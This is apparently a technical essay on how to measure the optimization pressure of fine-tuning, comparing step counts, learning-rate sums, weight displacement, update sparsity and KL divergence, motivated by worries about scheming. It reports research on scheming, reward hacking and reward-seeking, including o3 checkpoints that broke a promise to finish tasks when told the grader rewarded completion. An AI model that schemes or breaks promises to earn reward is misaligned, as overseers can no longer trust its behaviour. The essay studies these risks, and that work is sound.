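# Gradient steps, weight displacement and update sparsity as measures of fine-tuning's effect

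## What optimization pressure means and what a measure of it must do

Optimization pressure is how strongly a training run pushes a model toward whatever its objective rewards. It matters in AI safety because some proposals for avoiding dangerous models would limit the pressure that developers apply in the later stages of training. Setting such a limit requires a way to measure pressure. Several candidate measures require almost no computation, such as counting the training steps or subtracting the model's old weights from its new ones. But these measures respond to different things, and none of them was designed to measure pressure.

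### What fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and sampling one token after another produces a whole answer. Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and adjusts them further toward a narrower objective. The model's architecture usually stays the same, so everything fine-tuning did to the model is contained in the difference between the weights before and after.

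Fine-tuning can have a large effect on behaviour. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, answers George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and plant breeders' rights, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been fine-tuned, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

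We can treat the model as a policy, which is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over outputs $y$ given a prompt $x$. Fine-tuning for $T$ steps changes both the weights, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$, and the policy, from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_T$. The weight change causes the policy change, but the size of one does not determine the size of the other, and this is the source of most of the difficulties with measuring pressure.

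Developers fine-tune in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) they supply example outputs and make the model more likely to reproduce them, token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own outputs, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a second network that predicts human preferences, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks the answer, which is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

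$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\beta}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{RL} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

Training lowers both losses. Each contains $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of an output, averaged over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. SFT takes the outputs from an outside source $\pi_\beta$, such as human writers or another model, while RL samples them from the current policy, which makes it "on-policy". The RL loss also includes a factor $A(x,y)$, the advantage, which compares an output's reward with the rewards of other outputs to the same prompt. The advantage can be negative, so RL also pushes probability away from bad outputs, a mechanism that plain SFT lacks.

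### One policy-gradient step

RL methods that follow the second formula are called policy gradient methods. Each step samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and reweights them by their scores. For example, the policy might produce eight answers to an arithmetic problem, of which a checking program marks two as correct. The rewards are then two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used variant, subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The gradient is the direction in weight space that most quickly raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, weighted by these advantages. An optimizer, usually Adam, converts the gradient into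 a change in the weights, scaled by the learning rate. The next step samples from the slightly changed policy.

If all eight answers had been correct, or all eight had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the prompt would have contributed nothing to the gradient. The step count in a training log rises by one whether most of the prompts in the batch contributed to the gradient or very few did.

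### Why anyone wants to measure pressure

Much of the interest comes from a worry about scheming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "schemer" for a model that understands its training process and performs well in it as a way of gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. His basic reason for concern is that if good performance in training helps a model gain power, then a very wide range of goals would lead to good performance, and training might produce any of them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats RL as a process that selects among patterns of computation inside the model according to the behaviour they cause. It places schemers among the patterns this selection favours most, and expects pretraining, which ties the model to imitating human text, to matter less as RL continues. On that view, more RL gives selection more opportunity to produce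 a schemer, and a developer could lower the risk by keeping RL light. *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* defends the related claim that scaling up networks with pretraining and "light RLHF" will not plausibly produce a schemer, but "light" has no unit of measurement.

### Effort, change and selection

"Pressure" in these arguments can mean at least three things, and it is worth giving each its own name.

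Effort is the steps, learning rate, data and computing time that the developer puts into a run. The developer knows it before the run starts and can find it in the training log.

Change is what comes out, in the weights or in the policy. Nobody knows it until the run has happened.

Selection is how strongly the reward discriminates between candidate policies. If two policies earn exactly the same reward, the reward favours neither, but even a small difference can add up over a long run. Carlsmith uses a related term, "slack", for the room that training leaves to models that earn less than the maximum reward. He compares a financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind on profits, which has low slack, with one whose staff can drink martinis at lunch. He suspects that developers could reduce slack by training longer and on more data, which would link selection to effort, but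 he says he has no good way to make the idea precise and that it may mislead. He leans toward less slack because it leaves less doubt about what kind of model training produces, so his report, which supplies the vocabulary of scheming, does not straightforwardly support keeping RL light.

Effort and change can easily occur without selection. If a coin toss replaced the checking program in an RLVR run, advantages would still be non-zero, the optimizer would still take as many steps as in a real run, and the weights would still move. But on average the reward would favour no policy over any other.

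Selection without change also happens in less artificial cases. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many current models probably finish RL without learning some kinds of reward hacking (earning reward by cheating the test) that the reward would have favoured, because they never tried them during training. The reward distinguished sharply between the cheating policy and the honest one, but no sampled output cheated, so training had no cheating to reinforce.

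A small experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues shows that fine-tuning can change a network in ways the task does not require. They fine-tuned a three-layer network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones and counted any even label as correct for an even digit, so many different policies were equally correct. SFT used arbitrarily chosen correct labels, which pushed the network toward one particular correct policy. RL rewarded only correctness, so the network could end up at any of these policies, and at high accuracy it had lost less of its prior knowledge than under SFT. Some of the change under SFT therefore came from the arbitrary choice of labels.

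The scheming argument concerns selection, which depends heavily on what the training environments contain, but neither the log nor the weights record that directly. Carlsmith's example is a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins in environments where the only gold objects are coins. A model that wants gold coins and a model that wants anything gold earn the same reward, however intense the training. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, makes a similar point about reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about what earns reward and acting on it. It assumes that training runs until nothing more changes, so the number of steps doesn't affect the result. Whether reward-seeking takes over depends heavily on how diverse the environments are. Its author warns that several of the assumptions are unrealistic, but if the model is even roughly right, two runs with the same step count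 could differ greatly in what they select for.

### The measures

Six measures can be computed from the log and the weights alone. In the table, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\theta_t$ is the weights after that step, $d$ is the number of weights, and $W$ is one of the model's many weight matrices, which are rectangular blocks of weights. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

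| Measure | Formula | What it needs | Sense of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | $T$ | training log | effort |
| Sum of learning rates | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t$ | training log | effort |
| Path length | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \theta_t - \theta_{t-1} \rVert$ | weights after every step | change, including change later undone |
| Displacement | $\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert$ | weights before and after | net change |
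| Update sparsity | $\frac{1}{d}\,\#\{i : \theta_{T,i} = \theta_{0,i}\}$ | weights before and after | share of weights without net change |
| Update rank | $\mathrm{rank}(W_T - W_0)$ | weights before and after | number of independent directions of change |
| KL divergence | $\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x))$ | both models, run on a set of prompts | change in the policy |

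A toy example shows how these measures differ. A model has a single 2×2 weight matrix and a learning rate of 0.01, and each step moves one weight by exactly 0.01. Step one raises the top-left weight, step two lowers it again, and step three raises the top-right weight. The number of steps is 3, the summed learning rate is 0.03, and the path length is 0.03. Displacement is only 0.01 because the first two steps cancel. Three of the four weights end where they began, so update sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, is 75%, and the update has rank 1. The finding that RL alters only a sparse subnetwork of a model's weights is based on update sparsity.

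The last row of the table is an outsider. KL divergence compares what the two models would output, and ignores the weights altogether. For a given prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi_T) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and grows as the new policy gives low probability to outputs that the old one favoured. If the old model answered "yes" half the time and the new one answers "yes" nine times in ten, with "no" as the only alternative, the divergence is about 0.51 using natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives about 0.37, so a reported value means little without the direction. Real models have too many possible outputs to compute the full sum, so researchers estimate it from samples.

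KL divergence serves here as a standard of comparison because Shenfeld and colleagues found that it predicted how much a model forgot in fine-tuning, while the size of the weight change and the sparsity and rank of the update did not do so consistently. However, it covers only the prompts on which someone measures it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that models that behave identically in training can behave radically differently in deployment, depending on their motives. If so, a schemer and an honest model could show almost no divergence on training prompts, which is the case a safety limit would most need to catch.

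### Five tests

What should one ask of a measure of pressure? The following five tests apply to every candidate in the table.

1. Does it grow with training? A limit on a quantity that levels off or falls while the run continues will stop nothing.

2. Can one compare it across runs and model sizes? A step that averages over 1,000 outputs is a different thing from a step that averages over 50. Distances have a problem with size: if every weight moves by the same small amount, displacement grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model 100 times larger shows 10 times the displacement.

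3. Does it survive reparameterization, meaning a switch to different weights, or different coordinates for them, that compute the same function? In many networks one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten, divide those of the next by ten, and get identical outputs. Displacement registers that as a large move. KL divergence is zero.

4. Does it predict an outcome that someone cares about, such as skill at the new task, loss of old skills, or a change in what the model appears to aim at?

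5. Can a developer raise or lower it without changing the model's behaviour? A thousand extra steps at a learning rate of zero raise the step count and do nothing else. A researcher comparing past runs can often live with this flaw, but a regulator who sets a cap cannot, because the cap itself gives developers a motive to look for such tricks.

The fourth test is hardest to run for scheming, because there is so little of it to predict. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports no trace of it in the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 in ordinary training environments. Reward-seeking is the nearest outcome with measurements from a large production run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used four checkpoints saved from early to late in the RL training of OpenAI's o3, before any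 safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then measured whether behaviour followed the claim. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards task completion, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

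The rise was clear on some evaluations and mixed on others, and the method does not distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. Still, a measure of pressure ought to let developers apply a result like this to other training runs. "Early" and "late" are positions within one run of one model, so a developer with a different model, learning rate and set of environments cannot tell from them how much RL would produce the same shift.

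## Counting gradient steps and weighting them by the learning rate

Training logs record the number of gradient steps, and the obvious refinement is to weight each step by its learning rate. Whether either measure can be compared across runs depends mostly on the optimizer.

### Steps as elapsed time

In plain gradient descent, the optimizer computes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss and moves the weights a little way against it:

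$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and its loss is $\theta^2/2$, so the gradient equals $\theta$. Starting from 1, a single step at a learning rate of 0.1 takes the weight to 0.900. Ten steps at 0.01 take it to 0.904, and infinitely many infinitely small steps with the same total learning rate would take it to 0.905. The weight ends up in almost the same place each time because the learning rates always sum to 0.1. The summed learning rate therefore behaves like elapsed time, with the negative gradient as the velocity.

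Real training uses a different batch of data at each step. Shigida and Yu (2025), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*, a preliminary blog post, work through what happens when small updates on separate batches replace one combined update. For two batches, the result is

$$\theta_2 \approx \theta_0 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two batches' gradients at the starting weights and $H_2$ is the curvature of the second batch's loss. The middle term is exactly what one step on the added gradients would do. The last term depends on the order of the batches, but it shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so at small rates the time analogy holds up well.

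The summed learning rate measures elapsed time, not how far the weights move. If a developer multiplies the loss by ten, the weights move ten times as fast and travel farther for the same summed learning rate. So even under plain gradient descent, the sum is only useful for comparing runs that share a loss.

### What Adam changes

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the optimizer to keep two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient:

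$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient is 0.001 at every step, the fraction is 0.001/0.001, or 1. The fraction is also 1 if the gradient is 1,000 at every step, so the weight moves by $\eta$ per step in both cases. As Kingma and Ba point out, rescaling all the gradients by a constant leaves the step unchanged.

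This breaks the time analogy, because the velocity no longer depends on how steep the loss is. Under Adam, the summed learning rate is closer to a rough upper limit on how far each weight could move if every step pushed it in the same direction.

The ceiling is rough because the fraction can exceed 1. That happens when a weight's gradient has been tiny for a long time and then jumps, since $m_t$ reacts within about ten steps while $v_t$ takes hundreds. For a single spike after a long silence, Kingma and Ba's formula gives about 3.2 times the learning rate at the default settings ($\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$). A run of large gradients does more. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, constructed a sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large ones, and the ratio peaked at 6.57 after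 twelve of them. They prove a general bound of

$$|\Delta w| \le \eta \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}}$$

which is 10 times the learning rate at the defaults. A sharper version of the same argument gives 7.27. Many developers of large models set $\beta_2$ to 0.95 instead, which brings the simple bound down to 1.41.

In ordinary training the fraction should stay near 1 or below it. Miahi and Belilovsky argue that RL fine-tuning lacks the long stretches of zero gradient that the worst case requires, since about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at every step, though they haven't measured the fraction directly. Noise lowers the fraction because changes in the gradient's sign cancel in $m_t$ but not in $v_t$. For pure noise that is independent between steps, a short calculation gives a typical fraction of about 0.23 when $\beta_1$ is 0.9. Even random rewards would therefore move a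 typical weight by roughly a quarter of the learning rate at each step.

### An RL run and an SFT run compared

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO, for 400 steps at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. If each step moves a weight by the learning rate and every step agrees in sign, the weight travels

$$400 \times 3 \times 10^{-6} = 1.2 \times 10^{-3}$$

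The median weight in those models is 0.010 to 0.018 in magnitude, so the allowance is around a tenth of a typical weight. The weights actually move less than this because steps partly cancel.

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports SFT experiments on a Llama 3 model with about a billion parameters. Training made one pass over 100,000 examples from the Tulu 3 instruction data, with 32 examples per step, which takes about 3,100 steps. The best learning rate for full fine-tuning was $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If that rate is held constant, the learning rates sum to about 0.06, some fifty times the sum for the RL run. A linear decay to zero would halve the SFT sum.

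The SFT run's total is about fifty times larger because it took about eight times as many steps at about seven times the learning rate. Neither factor involves what the training rewarded, so the ratio may not mean that SFT applied fifty times the pressure. The ratio also depends on which runs are compared. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early large reasoning model, had 10,400 steps of RL. At the learning rate in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, the learning rates over those steps would sum to 0.03, half the SFT figure.

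### Batch size

A larger batch gives each step more samples to learn from, so models trained for the same number of steps can learn very different amounts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, call comparisons at equal numbers of updates inappropriate for this reason. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on mathematics, using 64 to 4,096 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. When they plotted accuracy against the number of responses used, the runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts per step followed nearly the same curve, but those with 2,048 and 4,096 departed from it.

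The settings in that experiment make it possible to work out what each measure would show for runs that had learned about equally well, here after 160,000 responses:

| Prompts per step | Learning rate | Steps | Summed learning rate | Sum of squared learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.71 × 10⁻⁶ | 313 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 256 | 1.41 × 10⁻⁶ | 78 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 0.55 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

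Across the table, the step count falls by a factor of 16 and the summed learning rate by a factor of 4. Only the sum of the squared learning rates stays constant. This is by construction, because the squared rate is proportional to the batch size and the number of steps is inversely proportional to it.

The square root comes from the way Adam handles noise. Noise dominated the gradient in these runs: for batches of up to 1,024 prompts, the gradient's size shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, as the average of random errors does. Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, so quadrupling the batch halves the divisor and doubles the useful part of each step. Doubling the learning rate as well makes each step four times as effective, in proportion to the number of samples it uses.

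*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adjusting the learning rate for batch size. Raising the rate in direct proportion to the batch size keeps the summed learning rate fixed for a given amount of data, but it made training unstable at 8,192 responses per step. At that size, the model learned more slowly with a constant rate, and training went best when the rate rose with the square root of the batch size. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, doubling the batch size without changing the learning rate meant that the model needed 67% more samples to reach the same accuracy.

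Li and colleagues acknowledge that runs with matching accuracy can have different policies, so the aligned runs may differ in ways that matter for safety. But the results are a problem for anyone who wants to cap RL by limiting steps, because a developer could use sixteen times the batch size and get the same training in a sixteenth of the steps.

### Reused samples, clipping, schedules and decay

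Li and colleagues took one step per batch of sampled responses. Other developers split the batch into pieces and take a step on each, or pass over the same responses several times, and the logged step count includes every update. The first update changes the policy, so later updates on that batch use responses sampled from an earlier version of the model.

GRPO limits the resulting drift with a clipping rule from PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older RL method. Once a token in a good answer has become more probable than it was at sampling time by a set margin, often 20%, it stops contributing to the gradient. On the first update, no token's probability has changed yet, so none are excluded. By the fourth update on the same responses, some tokens may have stopped contributing, and only the remaining ones determine the step.

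Many developers also clip the gradient as a whole, scaling it down whenever its length exceeds a threshold. This shortens the step in plain gradient descent. Adam's steps stay the same when every gradient shrinks by the same factor, for the reason Kingma and Ba give, so clipping changes them only when it shrinks some gradients more than others.

The summed learning rate properly handles only one complication, the learning rate schedule. Developers often raise the rate from zero over the first steps and then lower it linearly or along a cosine curve. The last hundred steps of such a run may change the model very little, but a step count gives them full weight. Summing the learning rates correctly gives them less weight, and padding a run with steps at a rate of zero doesn't increase the total.

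Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero regardless of the reward. In the usual version, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a setting such as 0.1. The time analogy still holds exactly for this part of the update, because the total shrinkage depends only on $\lambda$ and the summed learning rate. The shrinkage is tiny in fine-tuning. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, weight decay would shrink the weights by about 0.01% in the 400-step RL run above and about 0.6% in the SFT run.

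### Normalization layers

Neural networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. If a block of weights feeds directly into such a layer, the layer's output depends only on the block's direction. Multiplying the whole block by ten doesn't change the output, because the layer divides the ten out.

For these weights, the effective learning rate depends on how large the weights are. A step of length 0.01 perpendicular to a weight vector of length 1 turns it by about 0.01 radians. The same step turns a vector of length 10 by only about 0.001 radians. *AdamP* (2020) derives this relation for plain gradient descent, where the gradient of a scale-invariant block is always perpendicular to the block. Each step therefore lengthens the weights slightly, so the effective learning rate falls over the run even if the learning rate itself is constant.

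The slowdown matters less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because an allowance of a tenth of a typical weight lets the weights grow only slightly, and because only some of the weights in a typical language model are exactly scale-invariant. Comparing two models is a larger problem. If one had larger weights in its scale-invariant blocks after pretraining, the same learning rate rotates those weights less.

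### Steps that carry no reward signal

Prompts often add nothing to GRPO's gradient because all their sampled answers earn the same reward. (Their advantages would be zero divided by zero, which implementations set to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes.) *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 256 problems per step. Over the first 200 steps, only 34% of the answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model were in groups with mixed rewards, compared with 44% to 49% for two larger models.

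The share also changes during a run. With eight answers and a 50% chance of success on each, all eight succeed or all eight fail less than 1% of the time. This rises to 43% of the time at a 90% chance of success, and 92% at a 99% chance. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) therefore predicts that the useful part of the batch will shrink as the model improves. On tasks that the model mostly fails at first, the share of uniform groups can fall instead. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained an agent on multi-step household tasks in a simulator. Uniform groups made up between 10% and 90% of a batch, with an average of 42%, and their share drifted slowly downward as the agent began to succeed.

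If two-thirds of the prompts contribute zero, the average gradient is smaller, but Adam gradually restores much of the step's length. How quickly this happens depends on $\beta_2$, because Adam's running average of squared gradients has a half-life of about 700 steps at 0.999 and about 14 at 0.95. The restored step is still noisier because it uses fewer informative samples. When noise dominates, the useful part of a step grows with the square root of the number of informative samples, so a batch with 34% of its groups mixed gives a useful part about 58% as large as a batch in which every group is mixed.

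Even a batch in which every group has uniform rewards moves the weights. Adam's running average of past gradients fades by only a tenth per step, so the weights keep moving. Many objectives also include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and that penalty has a gradient whatever the rewards are. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated the effect with 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. On these problems, the penalty dominated the update. Such a step counts toward the total even though it pulls the policy back toward the starting model.

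Developers handle uniform groups differently, which makes logs harder to compare. Some keep sampling until they have a full batch of mixed groups. Li and colleagues filtered out uniform groups and counted only the remaining responses. *IsoCompute Playbook*'s final recipe keeps uniform groups. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that leaving them out of the loss raised the performance at which training levelled off.

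Before GRPO became popular, *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou et al., 2024) proved that the expected gradient for a prompt approaches zero as the standard deviation of its reward does, even if the model performs badly on that prompt. The experiments used GPT-2 and T5, which are small by current standards. On one question-answering dataset, the spread of a prompt's rewards before training had a correlation of 0.48 with how much RL changed its reward, compared with 0.05 for SFT. All the experiments used Adam, which did not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch without changing each prompt's share of it.

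Later work extends the result in two directions. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one, if it gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, derive something close to a corrected step count. For a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the policy gradient is

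$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,(1-p)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over correct and incorrect answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a prompt at 50% and about 0.01 for one at 99%, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation only partly makes up the difference. Suk and Duan then show that, for small steps, each update changes the log-odds of success, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, by about

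$$\eta_k\, w_k \cdot (g^+ - g^-)$$

Here $w_k$ is the direction of the update and $\eta_k$ is the length of the step in weight space, not the logged learning rate. If the sum of the positive terms stays bounded and the step lengths shrink fast enough, success on that prompt stalls below 100% no matter how many steps follow.

This is a more principled measure of pressure than anything in the log, because it counts only the movement in each step that the reward favours. But it is specific to one prompt, and using it requires computing $g^+$ and $g^-$ separately at every step.

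### LoRA's learning rates

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two small matrices beside it, so the model computes with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ a scaling setting. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that the best learning rate for LoRA is consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both SFT and RL. A fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. At their best rates, the two methods learned at almost the same pace in RL on a large set of mathematics problems. The LoRA run would therefore show ten times the summed learning rate for the same progress.

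Dividing a LoRA learning rate by ten does not always give the equivalent full fine-tuning rate, because the ratio between the two methods' best rates varies. Thinking Machines found preliminary evidence for a ratio of about 15 in runs of under roughly 100 steps. LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so changes to $A$ hardly affect the model at first, and the effective learning rate rises during the run even though the logged rate is constant. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* reproduced the tenfold ratio at a small $\alpha$, but found that with a large enough $\alpha$, LoRA worked well at the ordinary full fine-tuning rate. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) also identifies a configuration in which the best rate carries over from one method to the other.

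An exact symmetry makes the problem worse. Thinking Machines show that multiplying both LoRA learning rates by ten, making the initial $A$ ten times larger and dividing $\alpha$ by 100 leaves training under Adam unchanged, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. A developer could scale in the opposite direction to cut the summed learning rate of a LoRA run to a tenth, or a thousandth, and produce the same model.

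### Ordering checkpoints within a run

Most of these objections matter little within a single run, because the optimizer, the model and usually the batch size stay the same. A later checkpoint has had all the training of an earlier one plus some more, so its step count is always higher, though its net displacement may not be. Højmark and colleagues compared early and late checkpoints of o3 and needed only this ordering to show that reward-seeking increased with RL.

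The order of steps gives little information about how much training happened between them. Steps 100 to 200 may have used mostly mixed groups at a high learning rate, and steps 900 to 1,000 mostly solved problems at a low one. More training doesn't always produce a better policy either, since Suk and Duan's analysis also predicts that performance collapses when steps are too large for the signal. To estimate the spacing, a developer could log the number of responses and the share of mixed groups at each step. GRPO already computes the spread of rewards in every group, so this logging would add almost no overhead.

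## How far the weights move

Step counts and learning rates describe the effort that went into a training run. The apparent size of the resulting change in the weights depends on how size is defined and on whether to count movement that the run later reversed.

### Choosing a norm

A norm is a rule for turning many separate changes into one measure of size. For a weight matrix that training has changed by $\Delta W$, three norms are common:

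$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_1 = \sum_{i,j} |\Delta W_{ij}| \qquad \lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2} \qquad \lVert \Delta W \rVert_2 = \max_{\lVert x \rVert = 1} \lVert \Delta W x \rVert$$

The first is the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The second is the Frobenius norm, the ordinary straight-line (L2) distance applied to a matrix. It squares each change, so a few big changes count for more than many small ones that add up to the same total. The third is the spectral norm, the most that the change can alter the matrix's output for an input of length 1.

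The choice of norm can determine which of two runs counts as the larger change to a model. Suppose two runs start from the same 100×100 matrix. Run A raises all 10,000 weights by 0.01, while run B raises only the 100 diagonal weights, by 0.5 each.

| Norm of the change | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 100 | 50 |
| Frobenius | 1 | 5 |
| Spectral | 1 | 0.5 |

Run A's weight change is twice as large as run B's by the L1 and spectral norms, but run B's is five times as large as run A's by the Frobenius norm. Run A's change has the larger spectral norm because its small changes all add up for one kind of input, a vector whose entries are all equal. Run B changes the output for every input by exactly half the input's length.

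Researchers often divide the change by the size of the original weights. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, use the relative Frobenius displacement,

$$r_\Delta = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{pre}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{pre}} \rVert_F}$$

and pool the attention and feed-forward matrices of all layers. Pooling means that a small matrix can change a great deal without affecting the total much. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses an L1 version, $\sigma$, which divides the summed changes by the summed sizes of the old and new weights together. For small changes, $\sigma$ is about half the relative L1 change, so a $\sigma$ of 0.001 means that the average change was about 0.2% of the average weight.

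### Drift and wandering

If an optimizer takes 1,000 steps of length $s$ in the same direction, path length and displacement both equal $1{,}000s$. If each step instead points in a random direction, the expected squared displacement after $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_t \Delta\theta_t \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_t \lVert \Delta\theta_t \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{t<u} \mathbb{E}\,\langle \Delta\theta_t, \Delta\theta_u \rangle = T s^2$$

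because the products of different steps average to zero. The displacement is then about $\sqrt{1{,}000}\,s$, or $32s$.

Real training combines drift in a constant direction with random wandering. If a tenth of each step's length $s$ lies in a constant direction and the rest is random, 1,000 steps produce a drift of $100s$ and a wandering of about $31s$, for a total displacement of about $105s$. After only ten steps, the wandering would be about three times the drift. Drift grows in proportion to the number of steps and wandering only with its square root, so even a small constant component eventually contributes more to the displacement.

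Adam changes these figures because its running average of gradients makes successive steps correlated. If the gradients are pure noise, each step moves a typical weight by about 0.23 times the learning rate, and after $T$ steps the weight is about $\sqrt{T}$ learning rates from its starting value. Over 1,000 steps, the path is therefore about 7 times as long as the displacement, rather than 32 times.

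We can use this to estimate how much of a real run's displacement might be noise. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports an SFT run that trained about 360 million weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B for 1,840 Adam steps, with a learning rate that peaked at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and then followed a cosine decay. If every weight had moved by the full learning rate in the same direction at every step, the Frobenius displacement would have been about 350. The measured displacement was 10.4, close to the roughly 10 expected if the gradients had been pure noise, independent from step to step.

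The close agreement suggests that much of the displacement in an ordinary fine-tuning run may be noise. The agreement is partly luck, though, since the same calculation gives about 9 for SmolLM2-360M, which moved 14.9. The Qwen run could still have learned something, because a small consistent component of the movement could improve the model while adding little to the distance. A second run with a different random seed moved 10.5, but this is weak evidence that the two runs ended near each other, because two unrelated random walks with the same step sizes also cover almost identical distances in hundreds of millions of dimensions.

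### Comparing path length with displacement

The ratio of path length to displacement is 1 for a straight path and higher for a winding one. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, calls it tortuosity. Its interpretation depends on the number of steps. Without momentum, a ratio of 10 after 100 steps is what a simple random walk would produce, but the same ratio after 10,000 steps means that about a tenth of each step went in a consistent direction.

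The ratio also depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints, because the measured path omits any movement that reverses between two checkpoints. For 1,000 random steps, the path length is $1{,}000s$ if the developer measures every step. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the path has ten segments of about $10s$ each, so its length is only about $100s$ and the ratio falls from 32 to 3. A straight path would give a ratio of 1 in both cases. If only the starting and final weights are available, the ratio is always 1. Krishnagopal therefore repeats every path comparison with some of the checkpoints left out.

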